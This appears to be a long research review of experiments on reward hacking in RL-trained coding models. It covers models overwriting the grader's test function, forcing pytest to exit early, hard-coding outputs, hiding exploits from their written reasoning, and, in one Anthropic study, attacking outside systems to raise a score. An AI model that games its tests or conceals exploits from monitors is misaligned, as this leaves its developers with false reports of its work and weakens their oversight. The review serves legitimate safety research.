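GRPO only compares samples within a group, so nearly 99% of groups provide no information about the exploit. If each update covers 16 tasks, about 80% of updates contain no exploit. Luck therefore partly determines when the model starts using the exploit regularly, and whether it does so at all in a short run.

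Plain policy gradients also move more slowly when the exploit is rare. A policy gradient is the direction of parameter change that raises average reward fastest, and a strategy that appears in few samples contributes little to it. If a single parameter controls the log-odds, the equation gains an extra factor:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=\eta\,p(1-p)\,(r-s)$$

At 0.09% this factor is about 0.0009, so the log-odds initially grow over a thousand times more slowly than in the idealised version. Reaching half takes about 160 times as long for the same $\eta$. The eightfold difference between the two success rates remains, because $r-s$ still only scales the speed.

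GRPO offsets some of this by rescaling the rewards in each group, subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the standard deviation. Here too, an exploit is reinforced less when more honest solutions pass. If the exploit is the only passing sample out of 16, its rescaled reward is about 3.9. If 14 honest solutions also pass and one attempt fails, its rescaled reward is only 0.26, and if all 16 samples pass, it is zero.

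The model also assumes that $s$ never changes and is the same for every task. In practice, training usually improves honest success, and tasks vary in difficulty. A habit that an AI learns on tasks it can't solve may spread to tasks it can, because the same parameters serve both. Early exploits may fail, so $r$ can start low. A single program can also contain both a correct solution and an attempt to cheat, which the model assumes never happens.

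### A test function that the model could replace

The starting rate of 0.09% comes from an experiment with Qwen3-4B, a small open model. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* introduced a coding environment in which this model can overwrite the tests that grade it. The tasks are medium and hard problems from LeetCode, a website for practising programming interviews, with 992 problems for training and 113 for testing. The grader calls a function that runs the tests. If the model's program defines a function with the same name, the grader runs the model's version instead. The prompt includes the function's name but not the fact that the model can replace it.

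Before training, Qwen3-4B used or attempted the exploit in 0.09% of its answers. The researchers trained it with GRPO for 200 updates, with 16 answers per problem and 256 answers per update. An answer that passed earned 3 points, and correct formatting earned another 0.5. They counted an answer as reward hacking if it passed the model's own tests but failed the real ones.

The model began exploiting the loophole within about 80 to 100 updates. After training, about 79% of its answers to the test problems were reward hacks, compared with almost none after the same training with the loophole closed. In another 14% of answers, the model solved the problem but still replaced the test function, so it replaced the function in about 93% of its answers.

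Before training, Qwen3-4B solved about 20% of the training problems, which matches the lower success rate in the worked example. Suppose exploits reach half of all samples by update 90 at that success rate. According to the two-strategy model, they would take 720 updates to reach that share if honest success were 90%, and only about 0.6% of samples would contain exploits after 200 updates. A short run could therefore make it seem that a model with strong programming skill doesn't exploit the loophole, when the exploit is actually spreading slowly.

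Another possible explanation is that the original prompt led Qwen3-4B to treat supplying the test function as part of the task. The researchers checked this with two other prompts, one explaining that the function should raise an error for wrong answers and the other stating that defining the function would override the grading. The model learned to exploit the loophole with both, though the rate reached only about 21% with the first. They ran each variant once, so the lower rate could be chance, but it could also mean that some of the original 79% came from confusion about the function's purpose.

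A different run shows why the average success rate can mislead. The researchers added a detector that caught 90% of exploits and withheld the 3 points for passing from those. An exploit then earned 0.5 nine times out of ten and 3.5 otherwise, for an average of 0.8. A failed honest attempt earned less, at 0.5, so the exploit still became the model's dominant behavior. An honest attempt with success rate $s$ earns 0.5 + 3$s$ on average, so the exploit had the advantage only on problems that the model solved less than 10% of the time, but a model with a respectable average can have many such problems.

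### Failed exploits and a rebound

Qwen3-4B rarely attempted the exploit before training, but two other small models, Microsoft's Phi-4-mini and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B, attempted it often from the start, though they did it badly. Wu and Tang (2026) adapted the LeetCode environment for these two models in *When Reward Hacking Rebounds*. They chose them because both came out before RLVR became a standard part of development, so earlier reinforcement learning is less likely to have taught them to cheat.

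In about the first ten updates, both models often replaced the test function, but mostly with tests that their own solutions failed. They gained nothing from this and largely went back to solving the problems. After about 25 updates, they started replacing the function again, this time with one that checked nothing and printed that the tests had passed. This worked almost every time and soon became their main approach. Wu and Tang saw the same three phases in five runs of each model.

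They suspected that the models went back to cheating because honest solutions earned too little reward, and tested this in two ways. When they replaced the hard problems with easy ones, Phi-4-mini kept solving problems honestly and never returned to the exploit. Llama-3.2-3B, which solved fewer problems, still returned to it. They also capped the number of correct solutions that could contribute to each update, at values from 50 down to 10. The lower the cap, the sooner both models went back to cheating. This is good evidence for the $r-s$ term, since the cap reduced the reinforcement of honest solutions without changing the problems or the exploit.

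It is less clear what the honest phase contributed. Wu and Tang suggest that trying to solve the problems may have improved the models' understanding of what would pass, which then helped them write a better exploit. If so, this would be a small example of legitimate practice making a model better at exploiting. But the models had been failing with one kind of replacement, and if a few samples of another kind happened to work, that would be enough for training to reinforce it. The caps also seem to count against the suggestion, because reinforcing honest solutions less made the working exploit appear earlier. If the models had needed the practice, we might expect it to appear later. However, the models could still attempt honest solutions under the caps, so this result doesn't settle the question.

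By the end of training, Phi-4-mini exploited the loophole on 99.9% of the test problems and Llama-3.2-3B on 78.9%. Wu and Tang then removed the ability to replace the test function and compared these models with versions trained without it.

| Model | Loophole in training | LeetCode problems solved | HumanEval problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | Open | 1.2% | 57.3% |
| Phi-4-mini | Closed | 15.2% | 68.2% |
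| Llama-3.2-3B | Open | 1.9% | 43.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Closed | 6.8% | 48.7% |

The models that came to exploit the loophole almost constantly got much better at passing the verifier but worse at programming by both measures. Their scores fell much less on HumanEval, a separate set of short Python problems, than on problems that resembled the training set. This suggests that they could still program but had largely stopped trying to solve problems like those they trained on.

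### Passing a leaky check without solving the problem

The clearest way to separate exploiting from programming skill is to run two verifiers on the same submissions, one with known loopholes and one with those loopholes closed. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* does this before studying how exploits spread between models. The researchers trained four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters: two from the Qwen2.5-Coder series, Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-8B. They used hard competitive programming problems from the CodeContests collection, with 1,461 for training and 163 held back.

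The leaky check runs submissions through pytest, a common Python testing tool, and loads any extra files the model submits. This allows three exploits: stopping the test program early while signalling success, returning an object that tests as equal to every expected answer, and adding a settings file that relabels failures as passes. The strict check blocks all three by running the solution in isolation and comparing its outputs as plain text, but only the leaky check affected the reward.

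In one set of runs, the prompt described all three exploits. Its five versions ranged from asking the model to use them to saying that only dangerously misaligned systems would. With every version, the leaky pass rate rose over 500 updates in every model, while the strict pass rate stayed near zero. Almost all the passing submissions were exploits, and most of those stopped the tests early.

If the models had passed more often because they were becoming better programmers, the strict pass rate should have risen too. Both checks graded the same programs on the same tests, so differences in task difficulty can't explain why only one rate rose. This is strong evidence that a model can learn to exploit a verifier without a matching improvement at the task. It's weaker evidence that the models' programming didn't improve at all, since a small improvement might not show up on problems this hard.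 Honest success was also near zero, which is about the most favourable condition for exploits in the two-strategy model.

The experiment provides little evidence about whether programming skill helps a model find exploits, because the prompt already pointed them out. Each of the three exploits also takes only a few lines of code. Since noticing the exploits and carrying them out were both easy, training mainly changed the remaining factor, whether the model chose to use them.

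Telling the models not to cheat delayed the exploits and made them somewhat less common but did not prevent them. In the two-strategy model, an instruction like this lowers the starting rate $p_0$ and leaves the reward unchanged. Even a tenfold lower starting rate, 0.009% instead of 0.09%, would lengthen the time the exploit rate takes to reach half by only a third. The delay could be longer in practice because the model would also take longer to sample its first exploits. The prohibitions had a clearer effect on the reasoning the models wrote before the code, where both Qwen models hid or disguised almost all of their exploits, even though the 7-billion-parameter model still identified the same tricks as reward hacks when asked about them directly.

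### Why researchers supplied the exploits first

The practice of describing exploits to a model before training it follows MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, who published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* in November 2025. Their main finding was that models which learned to cheat in coding environments also misbehaved on unrelated tests. According to later studies that build on this work, the researchers taught models about the exploits by explaining them in the prompt or by synthetic document fine-tuning, in which the model trains on invented articles, papers and blog posts that mention them.

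The most direct explanation for this step is second-hand. Yudelson and Ivanov write in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* that Anthropic "reportedly had a very hard time" getting its model Claude to discover exploits without documents or prompting. This is consistent with exploits appearing too rarely in samples for training to reinforce them. If the report is accurate, Claude either lacked the knowledge or very seldom used it unprompted, and the difficulty doesn't show which.

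*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, an open replication by the UK government's AI Security Institute, shows how much the form of the knowledge matters. The researchers trained two sizes of Olmo 3, an open model with published training data, and two sizes of GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open models, on CodeContests problems with the same three types of exploit.

| Source of knowledge | Olmo 3 (7B and 32B) | GPT-OSS (20B and 120B) |
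|---|---|---|
| Description in the prompt, with a request not to use the exploits | Learned to exploit in most settings | Learned to exploit in most settings |
| About 70,000 synthetic documents | Learned to exploit | Did not learn |
| Both documents and description | Learned to exploit | Learned to exploit |

The documents taught the models about the exploits. When the researchers asked general questions about reward hacking, the models that had read the documents mentioned the specific exploits 25–30% of the time, compared with 0–7% for the original models. But before reinforcement learning, when the prompt did not describe or encourage the exploits, the models that had read the documents used them very rarely, and the original models never did.

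It's hard to say why the GPT-OSS models failed to learn from the documents. They had been through OpenAI's full training, including safety training, whereas the Olmo models in this part of the experiment had not been through any such stage. GPT-OSS may have been less likely to try the exploits, or the documents may have had less influence on a model that had more training.

To get exploits from document knowledge alone, the researchers also had to encourage exploration during reinforcement learning, for example by taking more samples per problem, which raises the chance that a group contains an exploit. In both the prompt and the document experiments, they used harder problems than in their first attempts. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored only about 5% on these problems. The added difficulty made exploitation more consistent, especially in the more capable models, as the two-strategy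 model predicts.

*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* comes closer to isolating the effect of the knowledge because it tested the documents and the reinforcement learning separately as well as together. Versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-14B and Gemma-3-12B that had only the documents or only the reinforcement learning rarely passed even the leaky check. On these problems, the models seem to have needed the documents to make the exploit available and the reward to make it common.

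That does not hold for every model and environment. Yudelson and Ivanov gave their models no documents or descriptions, and both GPT-OSS 120B and Kimi K2.5, a larger open model from Moonshot AI, found exploits fairly easily. The environments contained many kinds of loophole, and the researchers adjusted the mix during training to encourage exploration. They designed one environment so that no single trick would work on all its tasks, but both models found one that did. The models replaced the system programs that ran the tests with dummies that always reported success.

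GPT-OSS 120B learned to exploit the environment here with no help, although it had failed to learn from the documents in the institute's experiment. The environment is a more likely explanation than greater knowledge of exploits, which the model can hardly have had. It offered more ways to cheat and a gradual path towards them, though the two teams' training methods also differed in other respects. In most of its exploiting attempts, GPT-OSS first reasoned about how to solve the problem, then wrote that it could cheat and searched at length for a way to do so. Kimi never announced that it was cheating, and its most common exploit was to hard-code the expected outputs. In one of the environments, a set of repository tasks, Kimi never found an exploit.

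This experiment is better evidence that models can notice loopholes for themselves than the experiments that described the exploits in advance. But both models may have read about such exploits in pre-training, so training without hints does not show whether a model worked out an exploit by reasoning about the grader or remembered one. Models also discover exploits at different speeds, and EleutherAI found that its Qwen model was slow to learn them through reinforcement learning.

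### Character training before the loophole

If reward mostly changes whether a model chooses to exploit a loophole, training the model beforehand to choose otherwise might protect it. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, tested this with character training, which teaches a model to behave according to written principles. They used five rules, one of which was never to game an evaluation. They first trained GPT-OSS 20B on synthetic documents about the rules, then fine-tuned it on answers that followed them, and finally used reinforcement learning in which another model graded how well its answers followed the rules.

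They then trained the model in some of Yudelson and Ivanov's exploitable environments and measured its exploit rate on tasks from *ImpossibleBench*, whose tests contradict the task. Without character training, the exploit rate of GPT-OSS 20B on short programming problems rose from 3% to 38%. The character-trained versions also learned to exploit, both on these problems and on repository tasks. Mixing questions about the rules into about a quarter of each training step, and rewarding answers that followed the rules, did not reduce the exploit rate on coding tasks.

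The character-trained models may never have learned to apply the rule against gaming evaluations to coding. Before the exploitable training began, they already cheated on the impossible repository tasks about as often as the original GPT-OSS 20B. They had learned to cheat less on single-turn writing tasks that openly state a flawed grading rule. Part of that difference remained after the exploitable training, when they still cheated about half as often as the original model. So the failure could mean that the reward outweighed the rule, or that the models had learned the rule mainly for ordinary conversation. The questions that the researchers mixed in would not have fixed the second problem, because they were conversational too.

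The experiment used one model at one size and ran character training once for each version of the rules. Every environment in the later training was exploitable. Colognese and Ward, who state in their title that character training *can* mitigate reward hacking, had earlier trained models on a single trait, such as opposition to cheating. Khursheed and colleagues report that some of those anti-cheating models still learned to exploit, and that they more often left the exploit out of their reasoning. Khursheed and colleagues also found that, on repository tasks, automated monitors caught fewer of the character-trained models' exploits than of the original model's. Character training may therefore change which exploits a model uses, or how visible they are, even where it doesn't make them rarer.

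## Experiments that train models on exploits

When a loophole stays open throughout training, a model earns reward for the same few tricks, so it's hard to tell afterwards whether it has learned anything beyond them. To find out, researchers teach a model some exploits, usually by supervised fine-tuning on examples, and then test it on held-out exploits. If the model uses those too, it has learned something more general, which could be skill at finding and writing exploits, a disposition to use them, or both.

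### What would show that a skill had spread

If writing exploits is a matter of programming skill, training a model on some exploits should make it better at writing others, so it should succeed more often when asked for a held-out exploit. If only the inclination to use exploits generalizes, the model will use them more often without being asked, but they will be exploits it could already have written.

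Researchers therefore need to measure how often a model uses held-out exploits both when prompted to and when not. Even a rise in the prompted rate doesn't prove that the model has become a better programmer. It may not understand at first what it is being asked to do, and a few hundred examples can make that clear without improving its programming.

### Thirteen exploits taught, thirteen held back

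EleutherAI built its test bed, djinn, for this sort of comparison. It covers 26 types of exploit, ranging from trivial to fairly demanding, and each type has both a weak verifier and a secure one. In one of the harder types, the weak verifier computes the expected answers from the same data it has just passed to the program, so a program that changes the data also changes the expected answers. EleutherAI considered exploits of this kind relatively difficult for the best open coding models of the time.

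Each problem statement also contains a hint, disguised as a specification, log or error message, from which a reader could in principle deduce the exploit. A model can therefore find the exploit partly by reading carefully, which takes less insight than finding a flaw in an unfamiliar grader. The hints also make the test a slightly less reliable measure of propensity to reward hack, since a model could mistake a hint disguised as a specification for a real instruction and follow it in good faith.

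EleutherAI fine-tuned four models for ten epochs on 371 examples covering 13 types of exploit, then tested them on the other 13 types. The smallest model, Qwen 3 4B, missed many kinds of exploit. Its honest attempts also tended to fail on unusual inputs, which inflated its score on the one type where the weakness was a shortage of tests. EleutherAI did not study this model further.

Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B both used held-out exploits about 35% of the time when prompted to. Without prompting, GPT-OSS used them about 25% of the time and Qwen less than 5%. Fine-tuning raised the prompted rate in both model families, but clearly raised the unprompted rate only in GPT-OSS.

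The Qwen results show that a model can get better at producing exploits on request and still rarely use them. The experiment doesn't explain why the model families differ. They come from different developers, and their earlier training could have affected how readily each one generalises from the examples to its normal behaviour.

It's less clear that the increase in the prompted rate was a gain in skill. According to EleutherAI, fine-tuning mostly helped the models more reliably find exploits they could already find on request. But Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B could replace parts of the grader with stand-ins only after fine-tuning, even though the training examples did not include that type of exploit, which suggests some new ability.

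The held-out exploits were also fairly similar to the training ones. Every task was a programming problem with a weak verifier and a planted hint, so the examples could have taught the models one general strategy of looking for odd remarks about grading and acting on them. That strategy would help with all 13 new types but might be useless on a real software project, which has no planted hints.

### Why reinforcement learning was slow to find the exploits

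EleutherAI turned to fine-tuning after reinforcement learning produced little reward hacking. The reinforcement learning experiments mainly used the 8-billion and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen 3, which were fairly strong at coding and small enough for EleutherAI's budget. EleutherAI tried giving the models one attempt per problem, giving them feedback and a second attempt, changing the mix of exploits, and adjusting the training settings. The models learned to exploit very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. EleutherAI considered training with such prompts too unlike ordinary training to be useful.

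In one run, the gap between the weak verifier's reward and the secure one's grew about five times more slowly than the reward. Even this gap overstates the amount of exploiting, because many of the programs that contributed to it were genuine attempts to solve the task, with bugs that the weak verifier missed.

This result differs from that of the LeetCode experiment, in which the smaller Qwen3-4B learned an exploit within about 100 updates. Every LeetCode task had the same loophole, so each successful exploit reinforced a habit that would also work on the next task. In djinn, an exploit that works against one verifier usually fails against the others. EleutherAI suspects that Qwen 3 models don't readily generalise a propensity to exploit from one coding problem to another.

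The two-strategy model from the previous section can show how much this would matter. Suppose there are $n$ equally common types of exploit, and that reinforcing one type also raises the log-odds of each other type by a fraction $k$ of the amount. The log-odds of any one type then grow at the rate

$$\eta\,(r-s)\,\frac{1+(n-1)k}{n}$$

With 26 types of exploit and no carry-over between them ($k=0$), each exploit spreads 26 times more slowly than a single shared loophole would. If a fifth of the effect carries over, the slowdown is only about fourfold. A model that generalises its exploits can therefore learn the whole set in a run too short for another model to learn any of them, even if both are equally good programmers. This calculation is rough, and EleutherAI did not measure $k$, but it fits the contrast between the families after fine-tuning.

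### Early exploits that nobody seems to have planned

In a follow-up, EleutherAI looked at how exploiting develops during fine-tuning. It enlarged the set to 1,200 problems, all too hard for an existing model, DeepSeek Chat V3, to solve. It fine-tuned GPT-OSS 20B on 14 types of exploit, tested it on ten others and saved copies of the model, called checkpoints, along the way. (The write-up contradicts itself on a point that matters here. In one place it gives the training data as the 611 problems of the test set, but elsewhere it is clear that the training and test exploits did not overlap.)

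When the prompts didn't ask for exploits, the exploit rate on the test problems rose from about 0.03% at checkpoint 1 to 6.6% at checkpoint 44 and 61% at checkpoint 228. A control model that EleutherAI trained on ordinary data never reached a substantial exploit rate.

GPT-OSS writes out its reasoning before it answers. EleutherAI searched the reasoning behind successful exploits for words such as "exploit", "cheat" and "bypass" to check whether the model had reasoned about an exploit.

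| Checkpoint | Exploits examined | Reasoning with no such word | Median position of the first such word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 75% | 98.9% of the way through |
| 15 | 56 | 62.5% | 74.0% |
| 44 | 192 | 16.7% | 41.0% |

The first row is very weak evidence on its own because it covers only four exploits. Its 75% represents three of them, and its median position comes from the fourth. The second row is stronger evidence because it covers 56 exploits, at checkpoint 15. In 35 of them, the model never mentioned anything of the kind. EleutherAI describes the early exploits as looking accidental, with harmless reasoning that happened to end in exploitative code, and the exploits began to look deliberate only later.

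A second measurement points the same way. EleutherAI had started from the assumption that a model would most likely reason about an exploit before writing one. On that assumption, you can estimate the probability of a rare exploit by starting the model's reasoning with a few words about exploiting and correcting for how unlikely the model was to write those words itself:

$$P(\text{exploit})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\left[\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}\,E(y)\right]$$

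Here $y$ is the opening of the reasoning, $q(y)$ is the probability that the source of the openings produces it, and $p(y)$ is the probability that the model under study would write it unaided. $E(y)$ is 1 if the completed answer is an exploit and 0 otherwise. This method is called importance sampling. At checkpoint 1 it gave an exploit probability of about 3 in a billion, but the measured rate was about 3 in 10,000. By checkpoint 44 the estimate was within a factor of six of the measured rate.

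The estimate can be too low if the openings miss wordings the model would have used. But together with the word search, it suggests that the model produced most early exploits without explicitly reasoning about exploits.

In this experiment, the model started exploiting the grader before it reasoned about doing so. That doesn't fit well with the idea that a model studies a grader, spots its weakness and then writes code to get through. If the model shows no sign of having looked for an exploit, cleverness isn't a good explanation for why it found one.

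A word search misses cases where the model reasons its way to an exploit in neutral terms, for instance by noting that a log reveals the expected value and deciding to return it. The problem statements also presented some hints as clarifications of the evaluation method, so the model may have been deliberately following what it took to be the requirements rather than scheming.

The order may also differ when a model learns from reward rather than from examples. The GPT-OSS 120B model that Yudelson and Ivanov trained with reinforcement learning often wrote that it could cheat and then searched at length for a way. Released models also tend to give reasons. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI September 2026* (2026), a review by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), quotes Thaman's finding that 72% of reward hacking episodes in his benchmark included an explicit rationale. A rationale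 isn't evidence of great skill, though. The copy of GPT-OSS 20B that supplied EleutherAI's openings had learned exploits from answers without reasoning, but when it exploited with reasoning switched on, the reasoning generally showed an intention to exploit.

### Which exploits took longer to appear

Skill still played some role in the follow-up. EleutherAI saw no exploits for four of the ten test types until checkpoint 25. These were generally the more complicated types, such as watching the grader's internal values while it ran. The programming explanation predicts this pattern, because a model needs skill as well as willingness to write a difficult exploit.

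EleutherAI acknowledges that the pattern doesn't hold in every case. One of the four late types, in which the grader lets the submission supply its own checking function, takes very little code to exploit. By the last checkpoint, the model was exploiting the late types in 44% of attempts, compared with 61% overall, so the difficulty had delayed these exploits more than it had prevented them.

The model could also carry out many exploits long before it used them unprompted. At checkpoint 1, when fine-tuning had barely begun, EleutherAI gave it the first 100 words of reasoning from the copy trained on the test exploits. It then used exploits in 18.6% of cases, several hundred times its unprompted rate. Even a five-word opening raised the rate to 4.1%.

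Those openings came from a model that knew the exploits and went on to use them, so 100 words could well have revealed the exploit. Openings that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote for the same purpose led to exploits less than 1% of the time. I'd therefore be wary of treating 18.6% as the model's true ability.

 

Still, inability to write the code was not the main limit on a model that could already produce exploits at that rate from a suitable start.

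### School of Reward Hacks

The djinn examples were all programming exploits, so training on them could improve a model's skill and change its disposition at the same time. *School of Reward Hacks* (Taylor, Chua and colleagues, 2025) used examples that teach almost no technique. Its dataset has 1,073 short dialogues covering 35 low-stakes tasks, such as writing a poem, an email or a simple function. In each dialogue, the user sets a task and says how they will grade the answer, for example by running a few unit tests or looking for polite phrases. The assistant then gives a poor answer that does well on that measure. GPT-4o generated the dialogues, and a filter also based on GPT-4o removed any with harmful or dishonest content.

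The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini and two sizes of Qwen3 on the dialogues. The trained models gamed the evaluation more than both baselines did on all but two of the tests. Some tests resembled the training data, such as one where a model could repeat a key phrase to earn a higher score. In others, a model could choose its grader or rewrite its own reward function, and the trained models tended to pick the less knowledgeable grader and write functions that gave the maximum reward.

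Because the user states the grading rule, the tests mostly measure whether a model chooses to game it, rather than whether it notices that it can. A model may need little encouragement to do so. Khursheed and colleagues later used tasks from the same dataset and found that GPT-OSS 20B often gamed them before any training on exploitable environments.

A chess test required much more technical skill. The model played through a command line, and to cheat it had to read the game's code, find a weakness and carry out a multi-step plan to fake a win. After the training, GPT-4.1 attempted this in 94% of games, and the rate was high even when the prompt didn't suggest it. But when the prompt told it to hack the game, its success rate fell from 27% before the training to 8% after it.

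The training made the model far more inclined to cheat but considerably worse at it. With Qwen 3 32B in djinn, the exploit rate rose when the model was prompted to exploit, while unprompted exploiting stayed rare. Across the two experiments, ability and propensity each rose without the other, which would be hard to explain if both came from a single skill.

The exploits probably didn't cause the loss of ability. A control model trained on ordinary answers had a similar problem, which Taylor and colleagues attribute to the single-turn format of the data. A model trained only on one-reply dialogues gets no practice at long sequences of commands, and fine-tuning may weaken whatever skill it already had at them. The model could also get worse at honest work on long tasks, though a chess hack is a narrow test of that.

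Gaming still spread when the researchers mixed in a large majority of dialogues that contained no reward hacking. This matters for ordinary training data, where exploits are a small minority, as they were in the o4-mini answers that Khalifa and colleagues collected. So few exploits are unlikely to teach a model much about programming, but they might still affect what it treats as acceptable.

### Documents that contain no exploits

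Hu, Wright and colleagues (2025), in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, trained models at Anthropic on invented documents that discuss reward hacking but never demonstrate it. One set describes a Claude that always hacks its reward when it can, and the other describes a Claude that never does. Both sets use words related to reward hacking about equally often, so a difference between the resulting models should come from the documents' claims, not their vocabulary.

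The main test used requests that tempt a model to cut corners, such as one for a glowing product review based on mixed specifications. In the largest model, the first set of documents raised the rate of reward hacking from 4.7% to 9.1%, and the second lowered it to 3.5%. A separate model, Haiku, changed in much the same way. One exception was the second-largest model in the series, which didn't hack more after reading that Claude always does. The researchers don't know why. Some of the criteria for reward hacking were also so vague that a well-behaved model could meet them, for example by using pretentious language.

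A coding test was less ambiguous. The model saw simple Python problems and the grading code, which had a weakness that let a submission replace the test function. Comments in the code pointed out this weakness. Haiku models had first gone through a short round of reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct formatting.

| Documents | Attempts to replace the test function | Successful replacements |
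|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02% | None |
| Claude always hacks its reward | 0.09% | 0.03% |
| Claude never hacks its reward | 0.01% | None |

These rates are tiny, and the researchers present the whole project as preliminary. But the documents taught no technique, and the comments gave every model the same information about the flaw. The models differed in what they had read about how Claude behaves. Text can supply the knowledge needed for an exploit, as it did in the experiments with documents about specific loopholes, but it can also affect whether a model uses knowledge it got elsewhere.

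Programming skill again declined while exploit attempts increased. Models trained on the invented documents wrote correct Python functions less often than models that weren't. The Haiku model that attempted the most exploits was therefore a somewhat worse programmer than the one trained on none of them.

Later, more realistic training to be helpful and harmless assistants reduced the models' test replacements to zero or nearly zero, but some milder effects remained. In a further experiment, the researchers first suppressed reward-seeking with supervised fine-tuning, then used reinforcement learning that accepted both honest and hacked answers. All the models hacked more as a result, but those trained on documents describing Claude as always hacking reasoned about reward much more often than the others. Ordinary testing before the reinforcement learning would have missed this lasting effect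 of the documents.

Even a small change in how often a model initially exploits a coding loophole could matter once exploits earn reward. In the two-strategy model, raising the starting rate from 0.02% to 0.09% shortens the time until exploits make up half of all samples by only about 18%. The more important effect is that the first exploit, which appears by chance, turns up about four and a half times sooner on average, and training can't reinforce exploits before then.

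### From flattery to code

The idea that exploits on one kind of task can spread to another was familiar by 2024. Hu and colleagues cite one study from that year in which models trained on some exploitable tasks also exploited new ones. In another they cite, by Denison and colleagues, models worked through increasingly sophisticated opportunities to game a task, and some went on to tamper directly with their reward function. These results established that something carries over, but a higher rate of exploits on new tasks doesn't show whether what carries over is skill.

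Training a model on something unrelated to programming is one way to rule out programming skill as the cause of increased reward hacking in code. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) reports that training a model on sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, raised its rate of gaming code tasks from 4.2% to 28.3%. It also reports that training on code gaming raised sycophancy from 36.2% to 58.7%, although nothing rewarded sycophancy.

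Better programming can't plausibly explain the first of these results, because flattering a user gives a model no practice with test suites. The model must already have been able to game the code tasks and become more willing to do it. A broader skill could still explain the result if the model got better at predicting what any evaluator will reward. That skill is close to noticing exploits, and the experiment doesn't separate it from willingness to use them.

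The researchers also trained detectors to recognise each kind of gaming. The detectors for sycophancy and for answers padded to seem better each worked fairly well on the other behaviour, scoring 0.75 to 0.77, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Scores were only 0.55 to 0.62 between code gaming and either of the other two. The researchers link this to code gaming having a distinct representation inside the model. One behaviour can therefore make another more likely without the two being versions of the same technique.

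*Emergent Deceptive Behaviors in Reward-Optimizing LLMs*, a paper from a workshop at the 2025 NeurIPS machine learning conference, concludes instead that exploits are "generalizable skills" rather than narrow tricks. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train models in five "vulnerability games", each with a different flaw in a measure of success, a tool or the model's assessment of its own work. The models learned to exploit the flaws at the expense of doing the tasks correctly or safely. The exploits carried over to new tasks, and other models could learn them by training on data from a model that already had.

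Transfer is evidence that models learn more than isolated tricks, but it doesn't show that they learn a skill. A disposition to use exploits would also carry over to new tasks and pass from one model to another through examples.

Yudelson and Ivanov found that their models' learned propensity to exploit also carried over to held-out coding environments structured differently from the training ones. This makes it less likely that djinn's results depend entirely on its uniform format, although Yudelson and Ivanov's models learned from reward rather than from examples.

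### What the disposition is a disposition to do

Other experiments give mixed support to MacDiarmid and colleagues' finding that reward hacking can lead to misconduct on unrelated tasks. GPT-4.1 showed some unrelated misconduct after training on the full *School of Reward Hacks* dataset, but not after training on its coding tasks alone. The UK institute's *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports striking examples of misconduct but no consistently high rate across training runs. It also seems hard to prevent the spread by changing what a model believes about exploits. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tested about 56,000 documents that present reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour, and concluded that they do not prevent it.

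A larger experiment from Anthropic suggests that the disposition can be quite specific. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Richard Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) used large-scale reinforcement learning to train a model of the same class as Anthropic's Opus models on 80 real training environments that were exploitable. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), models had exploited some of these environments in earlier training runs, and reviewers had found the others exploitable.

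The model learned to exploit its tasks. In simulations, it also took serious unauthorised actions to improve its score, including attacks on computer systems outside the exercise. Its reasoning focused heavily on satisfying the grader. It appeared to behave properly when there was no clear grader or when no misconduct would score well. The researchers found no sign of self-preservation or of attempts to earn reward beyond the task at hand.

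The same model had never made an unauthorised attack in the simulations before this training. This comparison covers only unprompted behaviour, so the earlier model might still have been able to carry out the attacks on request. Large-scale reinforcement learning may also have improved the model's technical skill, but greater skill alone would not explain why the misconduct depended on having a grader to satisfy.

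## Experiments that train models only on legitimate tasks

The boldest prediction of the clever-code view is that a model trained only to solve programming problems properly should still become better at exploiting them. Testing this requires training that never rewards or demonstrates exploits.

### The ideal test

Such a test would start with two copies of one model. The first copy would get reinforcement learning on coding tasks whose verifier accepts only legitimate solutions. The second would get the same amount of reinforcement learning on something other than programming, because Thaman's comparison of sibling models suggested that reinforcement learning in general may increase reward hacking. The researchers would then check on new problems that the first copy had become the better programmer, since otherwise a change in its reward hacking couldn't be due to skill.

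Both copies then attempt tasks with loopholes, once when asked for exploits, to measure ability, and once without being asked, to measure propensity. The exploits need to range from trivial to difficult, because the programming reading predicts that ability will improve only on the difficult ones. The problem-solving reading also predicts that the model will find more loopholes. Neither reading predicts a change in propensity.

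A model's propensity to exploit is harder to measure when training also changes how often it succeeds honestly. Suppose a model uses an exploit only on problems it can't solve, and on 10% of those. If it solves 20% of all problems, it uses the exploit in 8% of attempts. If training raises its honest success rate to 60%, that figure falls to 4%, although the model treats the problems it can't solve exactly as before. The share of *passing* programs that are exploits falls even further, from about 29% to about 6%. A fair comparison would therefore use problems that the model can't solve honestly either before or after training.

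### LeetCode without the loophole

In the LeetCode study, Qwen3-4B learned to replace the function that ran its tests. The researchers also trained the model with that loophole closed, then tested it on problems where the loophole was open. *Steering RL Training*, a write-up of the study, reports that this model exploited the loophole about 0% of the time, like the untrained model, compared with 79% after training with the loophole open. The test used ten different names for the function, so the 79% rate can't come from remembering one name.

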